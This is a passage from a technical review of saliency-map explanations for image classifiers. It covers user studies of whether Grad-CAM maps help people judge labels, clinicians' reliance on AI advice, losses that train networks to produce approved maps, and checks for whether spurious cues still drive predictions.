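People who use a network usually want to know whether its label is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether labels from a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, were correct. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs and the rest judged labels for dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from another saliency method, or a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the network. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

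| Extra help | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The object finder did about as well as Grad-CAM in both tasks. This is a problem for the 2020 definition, which would count a map that neatly covers the object as accurate. Nguyen and colleagues also found that correct decisions correlated only weakly with how well a map matched a box around the object, at most 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

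The measured benefit of the maps also depended on the mix of right and wrong labels. Two thirds of the photographs had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool the network. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet images, people decided correctly 84.8% of the time with confidence scores alone and 88.8% with the best saliency maps. Maps that had given almost no benefit now seemed to add four percentage points.

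Part of this may be because explanations generally made people accept more labels, as Nguyen and colleagues report. But people with the object finder tended to reject more labels and still did better than those with confidence scores alone, so increased acceptance can't explain all of it.

Kim and colleagues used a stricter task in HIVE to reduce the influence of such a tendency. Participants saw one photograph with four maps, each for a different unnamed class, and chose the map for the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time for bird photographs that the network had labelled correctly, but only 26.4% of the time for those it had labelled wrongly. Chance was 25%. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they answered correctly for 53.6% of the wrongly labelled birds. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted,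 but almost no idea of whether the prediction was right.

People did slightly worse when the researchers named the true class in a version with ImageNet photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have led people to favour the map that best covered the object. The 2020 question also named the true class.

Later researchers have criticised HIVE's format. Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified some complicated explanations for participants, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people can't reliably give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. These objections mainly concern networks whose built-in explanations compare parts of images, so they hardly affect the Grad-CAM results.

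### Why the results differ

The next table compares people with and without maps in the studies that tested both. The maps are from Grad-CAM except in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

| Study | What people had to decide | Right without maps | Right with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Will the network find the cat or horse? | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Colin and colleagues | Will it answer "wolf" or "husky"? | 61.6% | 82.5% |
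| Colin and colleagues | Which plant family will it choose? | 75.2% | 82.6% |
| Colin and colleagues | Which fox will it choose? | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Is its ImageNet label right? | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Is its dog breed right? | 61.7% | 60.6% |

The maps helped a lot only in the task where one visible background cue, snow, determined most answers. People who noticed the snow could apply the rule to any new photograph. The network that detected cats and horses had no such rule, and its maps helped only a little.

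Predicting the network's answer also requires different knowledge from checking it. People need to know what the network uses to predict its answer for a wolf in snow, but they can check that answer if they know what a wolf looks like, which most people do without a map. They often don't know what a particular dog breed looks like, and a coloured patch on the dog's body doesn't show them how two breeds differ. The similar photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave people something to compare, which may be why they helped more on ImageNet, though they could still mislead people when two breeds looked almost identical.

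A map that helps an engineer find a spurious cue may therefore be useless to someone checking a single label. Evaluators should choose a task that matches how people will use the network, and they should not cite the wolf result as evidence that maps help users catch mistakes.

### Doctors and other experts

Incorrect advice misleads even experts, who should find it easier to overrule a network because they can often recognise a wrong answer themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI program. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

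*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) is a good model for reporting such effects, although the program it studies analyses sound rather than images. After clinicians saw the program's answer, their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the answer was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Where they had initially disagreed with the program, they adopted its answer in 39.2% of cases when it was right and 30.2% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy likewise rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice.

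These figures concern advice as a whole, so they do not show what a saliency map would add. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case where a map may have done harm. The program correctly called a lesion malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heat map focused on the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of "benign". Under the 2020 definition, this is Case 3, a right label with an inaccurate map. The researchers chose the case because it was controversial, and the readers might have rejected the label without a map too, so it only illustrates the risk.

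Chapagai and colleagues calculated whether people would gain by trusting only findings with well-placed maps. On X-rays from Vietnam, 56.6% of their convolutional network's findings were wrong. The error rate was 50.3% among the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest, and 42.1% among the half in which the network was most confident. At the hospital where the network was trained, the half with the best-placed maps was slightly worse than the whole set (64.8% wrong against 63.6%). A doctor who trusted findings only by where their maps concentrated would do better to use the confidence score, although no doctors took part and a doctor can see more in a map than this measure captures. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

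### A short test to add to a preference study

After the judges have sorted the images into the four cases, the evaluator can test with new users whether the approved maps help.

1. Draw ten images from each case, which gives 20 right labels and 20 wrong ones. Mix them and don't reveal how many are wrong.
2. Assign each user at random to one of three groups. One sees the photograph and the network's label. Another also sees the network's map. The third sees a decoy that marks the object without using the network.
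3. Ask the same question for every image: "The program's label is 'husky'. Would you accept it? Yes / No."
4. Calculate $r$, $w$ and the acceptance gap for each user, and compare the groups' average gaps.
5. Report the results for each case separately, and reweight them by how common the cases are in the random sample from the preference study.

The network has to make enough mistakes for the test to work. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) deliberately used a program that was wrong on 15 of 50 knee X-rays, because a nearly perfect one would give users few chances to show scepticism. Viewing conditions should also match normal use. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays on their own devices, which the paper mentions when discussing their unexpectedly low accuracy.

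If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with 50 users per group has a margin of error of about 10 points for the difference between two groups, so it would detect only a large benefit. Such a test could be inexpensive, since one HIVE study with 50 participants cost $70.

The maps help if the gap is clearly wider with the network's map than with the label alone or the decoy. If users accept more labels of both kinds and the gap stays the same, the maps persuade users without helping them judge the network. Results for single cases are more informative, as in this invented example.

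| Case | Accepted with label only | Accepted with the network's map |
|---|---|---|
| 1: right label, accurate map | 65% | 85% |
| 2: wrong label, accurate map | 45% | 65% |
| 3: right label, inaccurate map | 65% | 50% |
| 4: wrong label, inaccurate map | 45% | 30% |

These users trust a label more if its map looks good and less if the map looks bad. With ten images per case, the two effects cancel out, and the gap between the shares of right and wrong labels that users accept is 20 points with or without maps. In practice, the benefit depends on how common each case is. It can be calculated for Gao and colleagues' two networks that told men from women. The network trained only on labels had 306 images in Case 1 and 310 in Case 3, so users would accept (306 × 85 + 310 × 50) / 616, or 67%, of its right labels. They would accept 39% of its wrong ones, so the gap would widen from 20 to 29 points.

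Users would accept 79% of the right labels from the network trained on corrected maps, but also 56% of the wrong ones, because most of its errors came with approved maps.

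## Training a network to meet the definition

Gao and colleagues improved their second network's maps by correcting maps by hand and training the network to match the corrected versions. Halliwell and Lecue also used the saliency map in training, but their loss needs no corrections or outlines because it uses only the map's average value.

### The 2020 loss, term by term

For each training image, the program computes two numbers. The cross-entropy $CE$ is low if the network gives the true class a high probability. The map average $S$ is the sum of all the values in the Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM map, divided by the number of cells. The loss for one image is

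$$\lambda\,CE+(1-\lambda)\,S+CE\,(1-S)+S\,(1-CE)$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reported results use 0.9. The term $\lambda\,CE$ is the ordinary loss for the label. The term $(1-\lambda)\,S$ penalises maps with a high average, which Halliwell and Lecue call overly confident. The other two terms link the map to the label, using the map's strength as a proxy for its accuracy. According to the paper, they penalise a weak map when the label is right and a strong map when the label is wrong.

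However, $S$ does not depend on where the high values are. If ten of a map's 100 cells have the value 1 and the rest are 0, $S$ is 0.1 whether the ten cells cover the boat, the water or the sky. The loss does not include an outline of the object either, and the 29 users judged the maps only after training, so no term in the loss moves the map towards the object or towards anything users would approve.

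The two linking terms also have the wrong signs for their stated purpose. The table uses 0.1 as the low value and 0.9 as the high value, where $CE$ is low when the label is right and $S$ is high when the map is strong.

| Label | Map | CE | S | CE(1 − S) | S(1 − CE) | Sum of the two | Whole loss, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Strong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
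| Right | Weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Wrong | Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Wrong | Weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The linking terms are large when the label is right and the map is strong, or when the label is wrong and the map is weak. This is the reverse of the paper's description, because $CE$ is cross-entropy, which measures how wrong the label is. The terms would match the description if $CE$ measured how right the label is, as the probability of the true class does.

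The derivative of the whole loss with respect to $S$ is $2-\lambda-2\,CE$, or $1.1-2\,CE$ when $\lambda$ is 0.9. It is positive when $CE$ is below 0.55, which happens when the network gives the true class a probability above 0.58. For these images, training reduces the loss by lowering $S$, so it weakens the maps of the images the network labels most confidently and correctly.

Scaling the two terms makes the effect stronger. Cross-entropy can exceed 1, but Halliwell and Lecue report in a footnote that $CE$ and $S$ stayed between 0 and 1 when they divided each by the number of classes. A network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9, which becomes 0.0069 after the division. To reach 0.55, the original value would have to be 550, which never happens in practice. Training then lowers $S$ for every image, whether the label is right or wrong.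 Because both numbers are tiny, their product is negligible, and the formula reduces to about $1.9\,CE+1.1\,S$, which is ordinary training with a general penalty on the size of the map.

These results were calculated from the printed equations without checking the code, which may differ. If the code follows the equations, something else must explain why users preferred the retrained networks' maps. For example, the program may have scaled each map so that its highest value was 1. Lowering the average would then shrink the bright area, and a compact map may look better placed than a diffuse one.

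Halliwell and Lecue also give a loss for future versions that replaces $S$ with a pixel-wise cross-entropy $P$. It compares the network's map with a ground-truth map cell by cell and is high when the two differ. The linking terms become $CE(1-P)$ and $P(1-CE)$. Their signs fit the description, because the value of 0.82 now goes to a right label with a misplaced map and to a wrong label with a well-placed one.

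When $CE$ is above 0.55, this version of the loss falls as the map gets worse. As a side effect, the network learns to move the map off the object in images that it mislabels. This might help users, since a bad map would indicate a wrong label, but an engineer could no longer treat the map as a record of what the network used. The planned loss also needs a ground-truth map for every training image, which in practice means an annotation mask, and Halliwell and Lecue had no masks.

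### The cats and dogs experiment

Before the VGG-16 experiment, the paper reports a smaller one with MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network. Halliwell and Lecue took a copy trained on ImageNet, added a convolutional layer with 256 filters and a new output layer, and trained only these two layers to tell cats from dogs. With cross-entropy alone, the network labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly. The next table shows the results with the new loss and with each linking term removed. The SSIM compares the maps with those of the ordinary network, so a lower value means the maps changed more.

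| Loss | Accuracy, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, Guided Grad-CAM | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.4% | 98.7% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Without CE(1 − S) | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Without S(1 − CE) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0.85 | 0.94 |

All six networks were more accurate than the ordinary one, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Removing a linking term changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so neither term seems essential to the gain. The paper doesn't report the number of test images or any repeated runs for this experiment. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about one point.

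The SSIM values suggest that the code used the printed signs, although six numbers from what appear to be single runs can't confirm it. If $CE$ is 0.05, a plausible value for such an accurate network, the complete loss in the printed equations changes with $S$ at a rate of 1.00. The rate is 1.05 without $CE(1-S)$ and only 0.05 without $S(1-CE)$, so the maps should change most in the second row of the table and least in the third, as they did. If the code had used the probability of the true class instead of $CE$, the rates would have been −0.80 for the complete loss, 0.15 without the first linking term and −0.85 without the second, and the maps should have changed least in the second row.

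Training with this loss can update only one convolutional layer at a time, partly because Grad-CAM takes its gradients from one layer. Correcting an existing network therefore takes little computation, and Halliwell and Lecue suggest that engineers could remove a racial or gender bias this way without retraining from scratch. But a late layer can only recombine features from earlier layers, and the loss has no input that identifies a feature as biased. For the network that sorted doctors from nurses, a map of the face and a map of the stethoscope could have the same average.

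### Marking the pixels a network should ignore

Halliwell and Lecue write that they know of no earlier method for training convolutional networks to produce visually accurate maps. Others had already used the location of the evidence in training, though. In Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), an annotator marks pixels that should not affect the answer. The mask $A$ is 1 on these pixels and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the usual small penalty on large weights, the loss for one image is

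$$CE+\lambda_1\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log p_k\Big)^2$$

where $x_d$ is the value of pixel $d$ and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. The penalty is high if a small change to a forbidden pixel would change the network's probabilities. Suppose the gradients are 0.2 on a wolf's head, 0.1 on its body and 0.3 on the snow, and the annotator forbids the snow. The penalty is $\lambda_1$ × 0.09. If the head and the snow swap values, it falls to $\lambda_1$ × 0.04, although the average of the three gradients is still 0.2. An average like $S$ would miss the improvement.

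Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network without convolutional layers reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on a test set of ordinary digits. When they marked the squares as forbidden, the network matched its accuracy on the ordinary digits. On a toy dataset with two equally good rules, annotating about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, could make the network switch rules. When they put annotated images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

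If the mask covers the whole image, the penalty shrinks the gradients everywhere, which can by itself improve accuracy on new images. The 2020 loss similarly shrinks the whole map, which could explain why accuracy on cats and dogs rose even though the loss didn't use the animals' locations.

The penalty's weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to set. Engineers normally choose such a weight by checking accuracy on a validation set, but if those images contain the same spurious cue, the network that exploits the cue gets the best score. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. If the penalty is much larger, the network does no better than guessing.

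Somebody also has to know which pixels to forbid. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues train a network, forbid the pixels with the largest gradients, and train again. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but after further repetitions the network began to use the grey squares again in some cases.

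### Matching what people look at

HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, trains a network to rely on what people attend to. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues applied it to programs that answer questions about photographs. (Selvaraju also led the work on Grad-CAM.) Such programs often ignore the photograph and may, for example, answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas, even if the bananas shown are green.

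The attention data came from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. The method compares how important each region was to people with how strongly it affects the network's score for the correct answer, and penalises the network for each pair of regions it ranks in the opposite order from people. Suppose people's scores are 0.9 for a skateboard and 0.6 for a boy, but the network's gradients add up to 1 for the skateboard and 3 for the boy. This pair adds 2 to the loss. If the network ranked the two in the same order as people, the pair would add nothing, however different the numbers were. Another term in the loss keeps the answers accurate.

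Training with attention maps for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on a test set whose common answers differed from those in training, and from 62.9% to 63.4% on an ordinary test set. Maps for 1.5% of the data were enough for a gain of five points. Most of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions with a number as the answer. The study did not include a comparison network trained on scrambled attention maps, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on marking the right regions.

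Selvaraju and colleagues also trained the networks' attention weights, which control how much the networks take from each region, to match people's attention. Accuracy on the altered test set stayed at 39.4%. To find out why, they covered regions of the photographs and compared the effects on the answer with the network's attention weights and with its gradients. The rank correlation was 0.10 for the weights and 0.48 for the gradients. Supervising a display that is only weakly related to the answer can therefore change the display without changing the answers.

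The HINT study also tested whether the maps increased trust. Crowd workers compared maps from two image-captioning networks, and found the HINT network more reasonable in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT makes a network more trustworthy. But HINT trains a network to produce maps that resemble human judgement, so the workers' preference mostly confirms that the training achieved this.

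### Cheaper annotations

Drawing exact outlines takes time, so *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tested boxes instead, on two sets of everyday photographs, each showing several objects. It compared four losses. One, which Gao and colleagues had also used, rewards a map for filling the box evenly and staying out of the rest of the image. Another, the Energy loss, is the negative of the energy pointing game score, so it rewards a map for having a high share of its values inside the box, even if it doesn't fill the box.

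The choice of loss determines which standard of visual accuracy the network is trained to meet. The loss that trains the map to fill the box gave the best IoU and suits an evaluator who wants the map to cover the whole object. The Energy loss put the largest share of the map inside the box and kept it closer to the object there. It was also less sensitive to careless annotation. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, the Energy results hardly changed, while those of the other loss got markedly worse.

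On one dataset, boxes on 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised the share inside the box by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Some networks improved on both measures, but in general better placement came with somewhat worse classification. This is expected if the backgrounds still help on the test photographs.

Rao and colleagues also used a test set in which the background doesn't predict the class. In the Waterbirds-100 training images, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land, but in the test images both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land, the hardest group, from 43.4% to 56.1%. But guessing between the two classes would get 50%, so the network must still have relied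 heavily on the background.

Some recent methods avoid human marking. To teach robots by imitation, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces human annotations, which it describes as costly and prone to error, with maps from a model that processes images and text. Any mistakes in those maps carry over to the network. *AIM* (2025) describes a network that learns to mask parts of its own activation maps without extra annotations. Such a network can't learn from the labels alone that a cue is spurious if the cue appears with the label in every training image.

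### Whether the spurious cue loses its influence

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that better maps do not always accompany better behaviour. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays from two hospitals. In the training images, 90% of the healthy patients came from one hospital and 90% of the sick ones from the other. The test images reversed this pattern. A second task, detecting pneumonia, had the same design, with the direction of the X-ray beam in place of the hospital.

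The table shows the average test results over ten training runs. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower value means that the cue makes the network do worse than guessing. The IoU measures how much the plain gradient map overlaps with the annotation mask.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
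|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, much like the 2017 method, but takes the gradients of the difference between the two classes' scores. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the X-ray and for a copy with the area outside the mask shuffled. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the best AUC but worse maps than the ordinary network. On hearts, shuffling the area outside the mask gave the highest AUC but made the maps slightly worse.

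When neither the hospital nor the beam direction predicted the disease, the ordinary networks scored 0.93 and 0.76, while ActDiff scored 0.63 and 0.60. A method that helps against a strong cue can therefore greatly lower scores when there is no such cue.

Viviano and colleagues note that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test images were extreme. They also suggest that masks may fail because a filter learned from pixels inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it, or because a cue can lie inside the mask, where no penalty applies. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses human annotations to supervise the difference between the maps for two classes. This did not help on images like those in training, and it helped on only one harder task, detecting synthetic faces, where the AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651.

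In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report the most systematic test. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They compared losses that move the saliency map onto the clothing with losses that change the training image. One loss of the second kind, called sufficiency, also trains the network on copies in which a plain colour replaces everything except the clothing.

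Training on the map raised the share of the map's values that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on test images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training for sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. It worked best against squares and strongly matched backgrounds, which disappear when the surroundings are removed, and less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. The reported gains may be somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each loss by its accuracy on the same kind of random-cue test images.

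If an engineer already has outlines, these results suggest using them to change the images before using them to correct the maps. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work this requires. People label a few hundred images patch by patch, which is enough to train a second network that automates background swapping across the whole training set. Roder and Schweighofer report that this consistently beats earlier methods, even if no training image breaks the link between background and label. Like sufficiency, the method depends on being able to separate the cue from the object, so it would not have stopped the network that identified doctors by their faces.

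### Why training on the map makes approval less informative

An approved saliency map is evidence that a network is sound only if a faulty network would be less likely to get one. Suppose an engineer has 100 networks for telling wolves from huskies, of which 50 are sound and rely on the animal, and 50 are faulty and rely on the snow. With ordinary training, judges approve the maps of 40 sound networks and 15 faulty ones, so 40 of the 55 approved networks, or 73%, are sound.

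Now suppose the engineer trains all the networks so that their maps highlight the animal, but this doesn't change what the networks rely on. Judges approve 48 of the sound networks and 42 of the faulty ones. An approved network now has a 53% chance of being sound, hardly more than the 50% chance it had before anyone looked at its map.

Training may also fix some networks. If it fixes half of the faulty ones, 75 of the 100 are sound. Judges who approve 96% of sound networks and 84% of faulty ones would then approve 72 sound networks and 21 faulty ones, so 77% of the approved networks are sound. The maps raise the engineer's confidence by only two points, from 75% to 77%, and the rest of that confidence has to come from evidence that the training worked.

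Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A map can improve without a matching change in the network because it covers only part of the network's behaviour. Suppose the "wolf" score rises by 5 points as snow goes from 40% to 60% of the picture, and stays constant outside that range. In a photograph with 90% snow, the gradient on the snow is zero, so a penalty on that gradient is also zero, but removing all the snow would still lower the score by 5 points. Grad-CAM has a different gap, because its cells are coarse enough that snow around the wolf can be counted as part of the wolf.

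Training can also make maps more attractive without using the object's location. Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, train a network so that its plain gradients resemble its crisper Guided Backpropagation map. Each training step takes five passes through the network instead of two. On a benchmark with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.9% for one network and rose from 59.4% to 62.4% for another. The maps became less noisy and did better on insertion, but they did slightly worse on deletion in nine of ten comparisons. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test, so its crispness is a doubtful target for an explanation.

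The discount applies differently to the 2020 networks because their training did not aim directly at users' approval. Their printed loss rewards a low average rather than a well-placed map. Gao and colleagues' second network was trained directly for users' approval, so its joint share of 69.1% is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than the same figure would be for a network trained only on labels.

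### Checks on what training did not optimise

The most useful check is again a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Dembinsky and colleagues add artificial images that show either the object on a plain background or the cue without the object. They subtract accuracy on the cue-only images from accuracy on the object-only images, so a positive result means the network does better with the object. The next table shows how these checks could separate two invented networks whose maps look equally good.

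| | Labels only | Trained on maps, network A | Trained on maps, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved maps | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy, ordinary test images | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy, cue random | 60% | 61% | 80% |
| Accuracy, object only | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| Accuracy, cue only | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Object only minus cue only | −35 | −32 | 18 |

Network A has learned to produce better maps but still relies on the cue. Network B has become less dependent on it, which could explain its lower accuracy on ordinary images. Object-only images look unnatural, so a low score on them may partly reflect the missing background, and the comparison with the ordinary network matters more than any single score.

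Another check is to change the saliency method. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with plain gradients and then drew maps with six methods. The gains carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which alter parts of the image and measure the effect. The maps shown to judges should include some from a method outside the family used in training. If only maps from the training family improve, training has probably fitted the network to that method.

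A deletion test on the new network is worthwhile, but its results can be confusing. In one case with the coloured square, training with all four losses made the network more accurate on random cues and more reliant on the clothing, and its maps marked the clothing better. Yet the faithfulness scores fell for every saliency method. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had. The ordinary network's maps could score well because they correctly marked the square.

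The images for all these checks must not be used to train the network or to choose the weight of the map loss. The annotators who draw the training masks shouldn't judge the final maps either, since the network has learned their habits. If the budget allows one more network, the engineer can train it with the same number of masks moved to random places. If this network does as well on the random-cue images as the one trained with correct masks, the gain came from adding a penalty, not from showing the network where the object was.
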